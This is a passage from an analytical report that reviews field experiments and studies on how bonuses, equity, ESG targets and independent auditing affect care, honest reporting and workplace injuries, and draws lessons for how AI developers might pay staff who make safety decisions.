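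Pay for volume also changed how risky the loans looked to the officers, who rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers told the officers that nobody running the experiment would review the ratings. Even so, officers on volume pay rated loans as safer than other officers did, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They may have read less and so found fewer warning signs, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or talked themselves into believing that the loans were good. Cole and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

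This result is worrying for a company that relies on its own staff's risk assessments. If an AI developer rewarded people for launching models, its internal assessments might become more reassuring without any model becoming safer, even if the people writing them were sincere. A board using those assessments to check whether launch bonuses were causing harm would not detect the problem.

Delaying pay weakened the incentive to be careful. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees to read each extra section of a file. Those on pay for quality bought about 1.2 more sections per loan than those on the baseline scheme. When the same pay for quality came three months later, officers bought slightly fewer sections than those on the baseline scheme, who were paid immediately. People may value later money less because they are impatient, need cash or doubt they will receive it.

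However, delaying pay for volume seemed to make it less harmful. Officers still approved many loans, but those loans were more profitable than the ones approved when volume pay was immediate. This suggests that an AI developer should consider which bonuses it defers. Delaying a bonus for launching a model weakens the reason to launch too early, but delaying a bonus for careful testing may weaken the reason to test carefully.

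Cole and colleagues also tested something like a clawback. They gave some officers on pay for quality 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start of the session, which they would lose if they made enough bad decisions. Without this money, an officer whose penalties exceeded her rewards earned nothing. Officers who could lose the 200 rupees read a little more and had an approval rate about 3 percentage points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Cole and colleagues caution that a real loan officer can also lose her job, so the experiment probably understates how much people care about losses.

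Differences between people mattered more than differences in pay. Under baseline pay, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort read 45% more sections than one at the 25th percentile. Paying for quality instead raised the number of sections officers read by only 23%. An AI developer might therefore gain more by choosing careful people to make its safety decisions than by adjusting their bonuses.

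### Paying inspectors independently

The experiment closest to a risk evaluator's situation took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But audits often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, which suggests that auditors never took some of the readings.

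Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, of which 233 came under a new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the work. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
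- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

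Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Under the new system, such false readings were 80% less common, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's problem was its incentives more than a shortage of honest auditors.

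A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit also found that average pollution at plants under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

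The loan and factory experiments changed the pay of people doing the work, while the Gujarat trial changed who chose and paid the inspectors checking it. The same question arises when a developer's own shareholders judge whether its model is safe. Unlike most studies of pay, the Gujarat trial let researchers both compare the inspectors' reports with an independent measurement and see whether more honest reports led to less harm.

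Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment. The trial therefore can't show whether the proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash rather than shares would work on its own. Cash would resemble the flat fee, but the evaluator would still work for the company whose model she was assessing, and her managers could still pass her over for promotion or replace her, whereas a plant in Gujarat could no longer get rid of an auditor who wrote an unfavorable report.

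The same concern applies to outside evaluators, such as those Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic. If a developer can choose, pay and dismiss them, they will be more like auditors under Gujarat's old system than under its new one. An accurate report must also reach someone who will act on it. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant or shut it down, but an evaluator who reports only to a developer's management must rely on managers to act, and they may want to release the model.

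### What transfers to AI developers

The stakes in the experiments were tiny compared with those at AI companies. For a session, an Indian loan officer typically earned about one and a half times her $2.50 hourly wage, while an AI engineer may hold millions of dollars in shares. People might respond more strongly to larger sums, or a modest safety bonus might seem trivial beside them. The Chinese factories and the Gujarat trial are better guides in this respect, because they involved people's real jobs and the factory bonus was large relative to workers' pay.

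The tasks were also repetitive, and the results came quickly. In the loan experiment's data, more than 90% of defaults happened within five months, and one in six files was for a loan that defaulted. This made it possible to pay officers for good judgement. An AI developer could do something similar for common faults, such as security flaws that users report within weeks of a release, but not for rare catastrophes, because an evaluator might make only a handful of decisions about major models in her career and might never learn whether she was right.

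None of the experiments shows who would join or leave a company because of its pay, since the researchers could keep the same people in each group. The experiments also mostly studied people making decisions alone, whereas executives, engineers and evaluators at an AI developer may all influence a release.

The result most likely to carry over to AI developers is that people do worse work when nobody can trace it to them, since it appeared among factory workers in their ordinary jobs and agrees with the theory. Back-checks should also work for many AI safety tests, because a second team can rerun a test on exactly the same model. That is easier than measuring pollution that may have changed since the first visit. A developer could pick a fifth of its evaluators' results at random, have an independent group repeat those tests, and base part of the evaluators' pay on how well the results agree.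 Rerunning tests would not show whether the evaluators had chosen the right ones, or catch a mistake that both groups made.

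## Studies of ESG targets in executive pay

The experiments varied pay at random, but they involved small sums or junior staff. Boards at more than a thousand listed companies have tied top executives' pay to ESG targets, many of them on worker safety. Company filings show how boards write these targets and how often executives meet them. The targets' effects are harder to establish, because boards choose whether to adopt them.

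### How common the targets became

Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, linked executive pay to corporate social responsibility in 2004, and 37% did in 2013. Corporate social responsibility is an older term for much of what ESG covers. In *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) reviewed all 500 companies' proxy statements for the 2023 season and found ESG targets at 315 companies, or 63%.

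*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined 97 of the largest American companies. Of these, 52.6% used ESG measures in the chief executive's pay for 2020, according to Conversable Economist's *Qualms about Linking Executive Pay to Social Goals* (2023). These studies define ESG differently, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of the exact rate.

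Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, followed 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. The share that tied executive pay to at least one ESG target rose from 2% to 31%, with more than a third of the rise in the final year. At some point in the period, 59% of the French companies and 55% of the Australian ones used such a target, compared with 16% of the American ones. Worker safety was among the most common subjects, with 744 companies using a safety target and 172 using one for carbon emissions.

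Smaller American companies use these targets much less. In conference slides with the same title as their paper, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) reported early results showing that about 24% of 1,719 companies outside the S&P 500 had ESG targets. In 2023, every energy company in the S&P 500 had one, as did 90% of utilities but only 52% of information technology companies.

### How boards write them

Many boards base a share of the annual bonus on ESG targets, alongside the financial targets, and pay more than that share to executives who beat the ESG targets. Other boards use ESG as a modifier, which might raise or cut the whole bonus by up to 10%. Others include ESG in a scorecard of strategic goals and decide the overall mark themselves, so outsiders often can't tell how much ESG counted.

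ESG targets affected only a small share of chief executives' pay at the companies that Badawi and Bartlett studied. The targets made up 15% of the bonus on average, but the bonus was only 18% of target pay, and equity was 72%. ESG targets in the bonus therefore affected about 2.5% of pay, and only 1.2% at information technology companies. Just 48 companies put ESG targets into long-term equity awards, where they affected about 7% of pay at the companies that disclosed enough to calculate it.

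An ESG target might still matter if it weakened the reward for financial results, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies is best for work that is hard to measure. The evidence on whether this happens conflicts. Cohen and colleagues found that when companies used ESG targets, the weight on financial measures tended to rise and the weight on other non-financial measures tended to fall, although many companies did not disclose their weights. An article in ProMarket reported that ESG measures came with a weaker link between pay and financial performance, and argued that this might help managers make genuine social and environmental progress. If Cohen and colleagues are right, an AI developer that added a safety target might reduce the weight on another non-financial measure, such as staff development, and leave the reward for revenue intact.

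Boards also differ in how much they leave to their own judgement. Salesforce, a software company, published a numerical target for women in its global workforce, which outsiders could compare with the result. Mondelez, a food company, reported that it was "at expected progress" on women in leadership and Black representation in management but did not publish the targets. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that almost none of the companies in their sample disclosed enough for outsiders to assess the goals. American rules let a company withhold a target if publishing it would help competitors, and no rule explicitly requires a company to disclose whether its executives met their targets.

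Some board committees score executives generously. Microsoft's board based 10% of Satya Nadella's target bonus for fiscal 2022 on culture, diversity and sustainability, scored him at 165% and paid him about $1.24 million for that part. Its reasons included increases of at most one percentage point each in the shares of employees from several ethnic groups. Cognizant, a technology services company, lowered its 2022 target for gender diversity from 17.5% to 17.2% when assessing the results, citing labour shortages and women who had accepted jobs but not yet started. Committees can be generous with financial targets too. The committee at Brown-Forman, a drinks company, changed the period over which it compared growth with other companies, which raised that part of the payout from nothing to 77%.

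European boards seem to use their discretion in similar ways. In *All Hat and No Cattle?*, a 2024 working paper, Efing, Ehmann and colleagues studied European executives from 2013 to 2020. By the end of that period, about 60% of the executives had an ESG component in their pay, according to a summary of the paper by Mirova, an investment company. Efing and colleagues found that most of the measures were largely discretionary, carried negligible weight and barely affected how much an executive's pay could vary. Such weak measures were common in financial firms and large companies, especially for their most visible executives. Efing and colleagues consider this consistent with greenwashing, the practice of appearing responsible without changing much.

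### Why so few executives miss

Badawi and Bartlett knew of no earlier study that had checked whether executives achieved their ESG targets. They classified each ESG and financial target in the annual bonus as missed, met or exceeded.

| Result for the year | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every target | 188 (76%) | 212 (44%) |
| Met some and missed others | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
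| Missed every target | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |

Pay advisers suggest setting bonus targets that executives will meet about 60% of the time. By that standard, the ESG targets were too easy and the financial targets were somewhat too hard.

Missing data could explain part of the gap. Of the 304 companies with an ESG target in the bonus, 57 disclosed too little to classify. If all 57 had missed at least one ESG target, 62% of the 304 would still have met all of theirs, well above the 44% for financial targets. But if all 57 had missed every ESG target, 21% of the 304 would have missed them all, about the same as for financial targets. Both assumptions are extreme, though companies are presumably more willing to publicise success than failure.

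Badawi and Bartlett tested whether the high success rate is explained by executives taking ESG seriously and working hard at it. If so, companies with strong ESG records should succeed more often, and ratings should improve after companies meet their targets. Using scores from three ESG rating agencies, they found that a company's earlier score did not predict whether it met its targets. After allowing for industry and earlier scores, companies that met every target also had no better later scores than companies that missed some.

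The other explanation is that boards set easy targets, either to pay executives more or to satisfy investors who want to see progress. Badawi and Bartlett favour this explanation, mainly because a company was about 4 percentage points more likely to have met all its ESG targets for every extra 10 percentage points of shareholder votes against its pay plan. Success on financial targets had no such link to the vote. However, two more direct signs of weak oversight, the chief executive's share of the votes and rules that protect managers from shareholders, did not predict which companies met their ESG targets.

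In *ESG Overperformance?*, a response to the paper, Albuquerque (2025) suggests a third explanation, that executives may have more control over ESG results than over financial ones. Publishing a diversity plan, for example, is up to the company, while sales also depend on customers. She also points out that shareholders may have voted against the pay plan for reasons unrelated to ESG. The study also covers only a single year, and if 2022 was difficult for business, that would have hurt profits far more than progress on diversity.

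Thirty of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target missed a safety target. Safety targets were typically based on the rate of recordable injuries, which American companies must report to the federal workplace safety regulator. For example, the oil and gas producer EOG Resources met or beat its goals on emissions, gas capture and oil spills, but missed its goal on injuries. Badawi and Bartlett conclude that boards find it harder to set soft targets when the measure is standard and an outside body collects the data.

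Injury rates also depend on luck, so some companies may have missed safety targets that weren't demanding. But research on oil and gas companies by Vladimir Atanasov, Dirk Black and Maria Boutchkova supports the idea that scrutiny matters. Executives were more likely to reach targets that outsiders couldn't check, and they narrowly met such targets more often than they narrowly missed them. This pattern disappeared at companies with better governance or better whistleblower programmes.

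In early results for smaller companies, those in financial distress were more likely to have ESG targets but less likely to pay out on them, which Badawi and Bartlett take as tentative evidence against greenwashing. However, they used ChatGPT to classify these companies' filings, and when they tested a similar method on the S&P 500, the model agreed with their own classification of ESG results only 82% of the time.

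### Whether the targets change anything

Cohen and colleagues produced the most direct evidence that ESG targets can work. They compared changes in each company's direct carbon emissions in years with and without an ESG target, controlling for its size, profitability and other characteristics. ESG targets in general made no detectable difference, but targets specifically about carbon came with a statistically significant fall in emissions. The estimate for carbon targets was 11 times as large as the one for ESG targets in general. Targets on subjects such as safety, diversity or culture had no detectable effect on emissions, as one would expect if each target affected only its own subject.

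This does not prove that the pay caused the reduction. A company that has already decided to close a coal plant can safely promise its chief executive a bonus for lower emissions. Cohen and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly descriptive and the results as "not statistically strong". The amounts were also small. Among companies with ESG targets, a 1% cut in emissions came with a rise of about 0.05% in executives' salary and cash bonus, so an executive earning $2 million in cash would gain about $10,000 from a 10% cut. If the targets changed behavior, they may have done so mostly by showing managers and investors what the board cared about.

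Cohen and colleagues also found that companies with ESG targets improved on two of three ESG ratings. Badawi and Bartlett similarly found that companies with a target later scored about two points higher than others with two of the three agencies, after allowing for earlier scores. But they found no further gain for companies that met all their targets, so the improvement seems to have come from having a target rather than meeting it. Ratings depend largely on what companies disclose about themselves, so a company might earn a better one by announcing a target without changing its operations.

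The studies disagree about how these targets affect financial performance. Flammer, Hong and Minor concluded that adding social responsibility targets to executives' pay tended to improve it. Cohen and colleagues found no improvement in profitability and a slight fall in stock returns, which seemed to come from the carbon targets. One possible reason for the difference is that Flammer, Hong and Minor studied large American companies up to 2013, when few boards used such targets and those that did may have picked ones that were also good for business. Later adopters may have been responding more to investors who wanted lower emissions for their own sake.

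Optimists and sceptics disagree partly because they ask different questions. Cohen and colleagues mostly study who adopts ESG targets, and they found little sign that executives' greed drives the decision. Adopters did not pay their chief executives unusually well and had more independent directors. Badawi and Bartlett agree that companies with better ESG scores are more likely to adopt targets. A company scoring 10 points higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to have an ESG target in its bonus plan. Their doubts are mainly about how the committee assesses the results. A board could adopt a target for good reasons and then be reluctant to mark its executives down.

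Differences between companies could bias the results in either direction. Adopters tend to be larger, to have publicly promised to cut emissions and to have met recently with one of the three biggest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Such companies might have improved anyway, which would make the targets look more effective than they are. But adopters also tend to emit more carbon. A 2025 working paper by Franco, Imperatore and Ivanova, which Albuquerque cites, found that ESG bonuses were more common in industries where companies had broken more non-financial rules. If boards adopt targets because things are going badly, a simple comparison with other companies could hide a real benefit.

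The form of the target may explain more of the disagreement. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, 2024) compared explicit targets with arrangements that leave the link between pay and results implicit. For outcomes that companies can measure precisely, such as emissions, explicit targets came with better performance and implicit ones had no effect. For vaguer outcomes, such as community engagement, implicit arrangements worked and could work better than explicit ones. This fits the theory that a board willing to use its judgement honestly can reward work that a formula would miss.

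Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that better design would be enough. They argue that ESG measures usually cover only a small part of how a company affects people, so executives may improve what the measures cover and neglect the rest. They also think hard-to-check goals give executives another way to be overpaid. Ira Kay, who founded a firm that advises boards on pay, replied in the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans* that boards consider the interests of employees, customers and others because a company's survival and success depend on doing so. Kay's firm earns fees from such plans, but the emissions results give his side some support. The lack of disclosure makes the dispute hard to settle.

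### The retreat

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that companies were removing diversity targets from bonus plans under pressure from conservatives. As of June 2024, 66% of S&P 500 companies reported using diversity measures in pay, down from 2023 but up from 2021. That figure is higher than Badawi and Bartlett's 63% for all ESG targets in 2023, so the two counts must use different definitions and can't be compared to show a trend.

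By June 2025, Badawi and Bartlett were writing that ESG-based pay "is (was?) pervasive" among large American companies, and they expected the backlash to affect later filings. The five main studies don't cover the 2025 or 2026 proxy seasons, so they can't show how far companies have retreated, and the 63% figure may well be too high for today. The early pressure was on diversity targets. Safety targets may have survived better because they are less politically contentious, and those that use injury rates rely on figures companies must collect anyway.

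### What an AI safety target would inherit

Pay tied to a safety target at an AI developer would be small compared with an executive's equity, and the incentive would be weaker still if the board almost always paid out. Suppose a chief executive has target pay of $20 million, divided as at the average S&P 500 company, so that about $500,000 depends on the safety target. If boards pay out as readily as they do for ESG targets, she might have a 90% chance of receiving that money with ordinary care and a 95% chance with great care. The extra care would then add $25,000 to her expected pay, while a 1% rise in the share price would add $144,000 to the value of that year's equity award alone.

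The target would probably also be hard for outsiders to check. The chipmaker AMD kept its strategic milestones secret in 2023 because disclosing them would reveal its plans and timelines to competitors. An AI developer could make the same argument about safety milestones for models it has not released. No regulator collects a standard figure for AI safety as American regulators do for workplace injuries, so a board could set an easy target without outsiders noticing.

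Carbon targets are the encouraging precedent, because they were specific and companies could measure the result. A developer might have similar success with a target such as fixing serious security flaws within 30 days. The quality of a risk assessment is more like community engagement, for which discretion worked better in Michaely's study. But discretion depends on directors being willing to give low marks in a profitable year, and few boards in Badawi and Bartlett's sample did so for ESG.

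The early retreat from diversity targets shows that companies can drop targets soon after investors or politicians change their minds. A developer that adopted a safety target mainly to reassure the public after an accident might likewise quietly drop it once attention had moved on.

Efing and colleagues' research suggests that avoiding financial losses is a more durable motive for tying pay to ESG targets. Energy, utility and manufacturing companies tended to use binding ESG measures with larger weights, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024). Poor performance in those industries costs companies money through wasted energy or regulatory penalties. In an account of the research, the business school HEC Paris therefore recommends taxes or tradable permits that make companies pay for the harm they do, rather than rules about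 pay packages. For AI, the equivalent would be strict liability or compulsory insurance. If accidents cost developers more, their boards would have a reason to set demanding safety targets, whereas a law that merely required such targets might produce ones that executives almost never miss.

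## Studies of pay and injuries in hazardous industries

Worker injuries are a better test of safety-linked pay than ESG ratings, because they are the harm that safety targets exist to prevent. American employers also have to record them, so researchers can compare thousands of workplaces over many years. Most of this research, though, is about whether more people get hurt when managers have more to gain from production, or when executives and workers hold more equity, rather than about safety targets.

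### Few direct tests

No one appears to have shown that a safety target in an executive's bonus reduces deaths, and the evidence on injuries is thin. The closest test is *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper from an American Accounting Association meeting in January 2022. It found fewer injuries at companies that tied pay to workplace safety, and more injuries at companies whose bonuses responded more strongly to performance. These are only associations, and the abstract doesn't give their size. As with carbon targets, boards may have promised the bonuses where results were already improving.

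The same paper examined reforms in the early 2000s that pushed American companies to appoint a majority of independent directors. At companies that had to change their boards, injuries rose and safety targets in executives' contracts became less common. One possible reason is that independent directors focus more on short-term earnings.

Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang studied the same change and found the opposite. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) uses data from 1996 to 2008 to compare workplaces whose owners had to adopt independent boards with those whose owners didn't. Injury and illness rates in the first group fell by 9% of the average rate, relative to the others, and the chance of breaking federal safety standards fell by 17%. The affected companies also spent more on safety and became more likely to put safety benchmarks in the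 chief executive's contract.

The reform can't have had both effects on the same companies, so differences in the companies studied or the methods used must explain some of the disagreement. Guo and Wang found the gains mainly where long-term, employee-friendly investors held more of the shares, so a sample with fewer such companies might show no gain. If they are right, independent directors at an AI developer might improve safety only as much as its main shareholders want.

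In both studies, injuries fell where safety targets became more common and rose where they became rarer. The targets may have helped, but boards that cared about safety may also have adopted them alongside more effective measures, such as better equipment.

China is a rare case of a government directly rewarding a low death count, although it rewarded officials rather than executives. In 2004 it introduced "death ceilings" to limit accidental deaths, and officials whose provinces exceeded a ceiling risked losing promotions. *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes his research on the policy with Yongxiang Wang. They found that reported deaths landed just below a ceiling much more often than just above it, which suggests that officials adjusted the figures. Deaths fell more in provinces that also gave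 city officials safety incentives, so the programme may have saved lives as well as distorting the count.

### When output becomes more valuable

Pressure to meet financial targets seems to cause injuries. *Financial goals directly impact employee safety* (EHS Today, 2017) describes a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, who used 14 years of injury data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Companies that met or narrowly beat stock analysts' earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies.

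Managers of these companies may have had the most to gain from cutting corners. A company about to beat the forecast comfortably doesn't need to cut corners, and one about to miss it badly gains little from doing so. Injuries were also higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. Magelssen (2017), in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, quotes Ozel's explanation that a company's share price falls significantly after it misses a forecast. A miss can also damage the chief executive's career.

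The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, at companies with many government contracts, and in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more. This suggests that outside pressure can offset some of the temptation. Caskey and Ozel studied earnings forecasts rather than pay, so their results don't show how much of the temptation came from bonuses. Lloyd's Register Foundation's research review *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) also associates executives' focus on short-term results with more injuries.

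Attention from investors can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may improve safety by watching a company, but worsen it by setting a target that its managers feel they must reach.

Metal mines provide stronger evidence about cause and effect. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines the quarterly reports that American mines sent to their safety regulator from 1983 to 2015 with the world prices of 16 metals. No single mine can move the world price of gold or copper, so a price rise works almost like an experiment that suddenly makes a mine's output more valuable.

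In their model, a mine chooses its output q and its safety equipment E to make its profit as large as possible:

pq − κA(q, T(q), E) − RE

Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents and κ is what each accident costs the mine. T is safety training, which takes up working time and so shrinks as output grows. R is the cost of a unit of equipment, which falls when the mine's finances improve because lenders then offer better terms. A higher price leads the mine to produce more and train less, which causes accidents. But it also helps the mine afford better equipment, which prevents accidents. The theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

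The harmful effect was larger in the data. When a metal's price rose by 1%, the mines producing it had 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker in the following quarter, so a 20% rise would mean about 3% more. Inspectors also found 0.13% more violations of health and safety rules, and 0.05% more of the kind they blamed on negligence or wilful conduct. The pressure more likely came from the people running the mines than from miners' own pay, because most miners earned an hourly wage, and Charles and colleagues found no evidence that the terms of their bonuses changed with metal prices.

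Charles and colleagues isolated the effect of having more money by looking at companies that owned several mines. When the price of one metal rose, a company's mines that produced other metals had fewer injuries. Those mines could receive some of the extra cash, but their own output was worth no more than before, so the company had no new reason to speed up production there.

Both effects apply to an AI developer when investors become more enthusiastic. It has more money for safety work, but each month of delay costs it more. The mining model also implies that penalties for accidents must rise in proportion to the rewards for output. In its simple form, the mine's output and training depend on the price, p, divided by the cost of an accident, κ. If the price doubles, the cost of an accident must double too, or managers will produce more and train less. A fixed safety bonus of $100,000 would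 likewise have much less effect at a developer whose valuation had doubled.

### Executives' options

Shares and options may affect safety differently, and researchers use two measures to separate their effects. Delta is how much an executive's wealth changes when the share price changes, and vega is how much it changes when the share price becomes more volatile. Ordinary shares have a delta but almost no vega, while options have both because they limit the holder's losses but not her gains.

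*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) examined workplace violations that drew federal penalties above $5,000 at 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. When a chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. Delta made no detectable difference.

The effect is small in absolute terms. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so 6.7% more is about one extra violation every 37 years. The link only narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis. It was stronger at companies that had cut discretionary spending, laid off many workers or raised production per employee, and weaker where directors were less busy.

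The violations include breaches of labour law as well as safety rules, so they are a poor measure of physical harm. Chircop and colleagues also excluded mining and construction, where accidents tend to be more severe. But the two largest industries in their sample were business services and electronic equipment, so it resembles AI developers more than a sample of mines would. The 2022 conference paper supports part of their result, since it found more injuries at companies with a high vega. Unlike their study, it associated delta with fewer injuries.

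To test whether options caused the violations, Chircop and colleagues used an accounting rule that took effect in 2005 and made companies count stock options as an expense. Many companies then granted fewer options. Violations and penalties fell at the companies that had relied most on options, relative to those that had relied least. However, some companies replaced options with shares that vest only if the company meets performance targets. Chircop and colleagues note that such shares can also reward risk-taking without raising vega, so a board that wanted to discourage it would have to look beyond options.

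### Equity for ordinary workers

Options seem to have the opposite effect when companies give them to the wider workforce. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found lower injury rates at companies that did this. They also compared companies before and after the 2005 accounting rule, and used a second statistical method to check that the options were the cause. The version in *Management Science* reaches the same conclusion, but its abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

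They explain the result mainly by retention and cooperation. Options that take years to vest give workers a reason to stay, and experienced workers presumably know the dangers of their jobs better. Workers who own part of the company also have more reason to help each other and to correct a careless colleague. The effect was larger at companies where workers change jobs more often and where they can more easily leave the work to others, which fits this explanation.

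This research and the research on chief executives both rely on the same accounting rule, which reduced options for executives and ordinary staff at once. Chircop and colleagues assume that the rule affected violations only through the chief executive's pay. If Chen and colleagues are right, the loss of employee options would also have affected safety, which makes that assumption doubtful. The two effects would partly cancel out, so each might be larger than the research suggests. Both results are less secure than they would be if the rule had changed only one group's pay.

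Workplaces with employee share ownership plans, which give workers shares rather than options, also seem to have fewer safety incidents. Rutgers (2024) estimated the difference at 0.44 to 0.66 incidents a year per 100 full-time workers, or 9% to 13% of the average. The estimate allows for differences in industry, union status and company size, among other things, but companies that share ownership may also treat their workers better in other ways.

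This evidence is the best reply to the claim that staff equity makes companies careless. If equity only encouraged people to hurry, workers who held it should have been injured more often. But a machinist who removes the guard from a machine to work faster risks her own hand, and a higher share price is unlikely to be worth that to her. She already had a reason to care about her own safety, and equity gives her a reason to care about her colleagues' safety too.

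Factory workers have a personal reason to prevent accidents because they could be injured, whereas most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm work outside the company that developed it. In this respect, an engineer with a large equity stake is more like a chief executive, whose decisions put other people at risk, than a factory worker. A randomised trial in small and medium-sized firms suggests that personal risk matters. In *Is workplace safety everybody's business*, Brahm, Lafortune and Tessada (2018) sent safety information to managers at some firms and to workers at others. Only the information sent to workers led to a large and lasting fall in accidents. This may be because workers were the ones at risk of injury, though they may also have been better placed to act on the information.

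Some of the benefits might still carry over to AI developers. Equity that vests over several years could keep experienced risk evaluators from leaving, and their knowledge of earlier models could help them notice a problem with a new one. Cooperation is less certain to help, because colleagues who share the gains from a launch might check each other's work more carefully, or they might press a hesitant evaluator to approve the launch. The amounts also differ, since an ordinary worker's options are usually worth far less than her salary over the years she holds them, whereas some AI staff hold stakes worth many times their salary over the same period.

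### Injuries that nobody reports

All the injury research depends on records that employers keep themselves. When a worker reports an injury, her employer must log it if, for example, she needs time off or medical treatment beyond first aid. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA uses these records to choose which workplaces to inspect and that many insurers use them to set premiums. An employer therefore has a reason to record fewer injuries even if no one's bonus depends on the number.

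Bonuses can give workers another reason not to report injuries. GAO distinguished rate-based programmes, which reward low injury rates, from behaviour-based programmes, which reward safe behaviour. A rate-based programme might pay each worker $100 for a year without a reported injury, while a behaviour-based one might give a gift card to anyone who points out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based programmes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. If a whole crew shares a rate-based bonus, a worker who reports a cut hand in December can cost her colleagues the bonus.

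GAO found six studies on the effects of safety incentive programmes, only two of which examined whether the programmes affected injury reporting. Neither found a relationship, but experts and industry officials told GAO that rate-based programmes might discourage workers from reporting injuries. Two studies are too few to settle the question, especially since unreported injuries are hard to count without a second source, such as hospital records.

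The size of the reward probably affects whether employees report injuries. In a 2018 article for SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, Juliet Fitzpatrick suggests that most employees would readily report an injury if it meant their department lost a pizza party, but might hesitate if it meant losing their annual bonuses. She recommends rewarding safety training and reports of near misses instead.

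Concealing a few incidents could produce effects as large as those in the research. The Rutgers estimate is roughly half an incident a year per 100 workers, so a workplace with 100 workers could match it by leaving one incident out of its records every two years. Concealment could also explain why companies with safety targets record fewer injuries, which weakens the only direct evidence that the targets work.

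Underreporting is a less likely explanation for some of the other results. Managers trying to reach an earnings forecast would presumably hide injuries rather than invent them, so the true increase in injuries in Caskey and Ozel's study may be larger than 12%. In the mines, government inspectors found more violations when prices rose, without relying on workers to report them. Chen and colleagues checked whether workers with options were less willing to blow the whistle on safety problems, and concluded that this didn't explain the lower injury rates.

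Even a complete count would mostly reflect personal safety, the prevention of individual injuries such as falls. Process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions, can be poor at a workplace where few people get hurt. NACD, an association of company directors, points out that the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work when it exploded in 2010. A catastrophe at an AI developer would be more like an explosion than a fall, so even strong evidence that bonuses reduce injuries would not settle whether they help prevent catastrophes.

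American regulators have changed their position on injury-based bonuses. David Michaels, who led OSHA under President Obama, said that the agency strongly disapproved of "bonuses for managers that drive down injury rates", according to the lawyers Downs and Conn. OSHA also barred employers with rate-based programmes from its two schemes that exempt exemplary workplaces from routine inspections. The ban covered both schemes by September 2013, according to GAO. In May 2016 OSHA adopted a rule against punishing workers who report injuries. Its explanation of the rule suggested that incentive programmes were generally suspect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018).

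OSHA (2018) kept the rule but took a more favourable view of the programmes. Its October 2018 memo allows an employer to withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, or to judge managers by their unit's injuries, as long as it takes adequate precautions to ensure employees feel free to report. OSHA warned that a statement promising no retaliation may not be enough, particularly when someone would lose a substantial reward by reporting. It suggested rewarding employees who identify unsafe conditions, training everyone in their right to report, and measuring how willing people are to report. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, was still listing the memo in May 2026, which suggests that it remained in effect.

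An AI developer that tied bonuses to a low number of incidents would need these precautions even more. An injured worker often has a personal reason to report the injury, because she may need medical care and compensation for lost wages. An evaluator who sees a model behave strangely in a test loses nothing if the result is left out of the incident log, and she may gain if she holds shares or expects a bonus.

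## Deferred pay, bonus caps and clawbacks in banking and beyond

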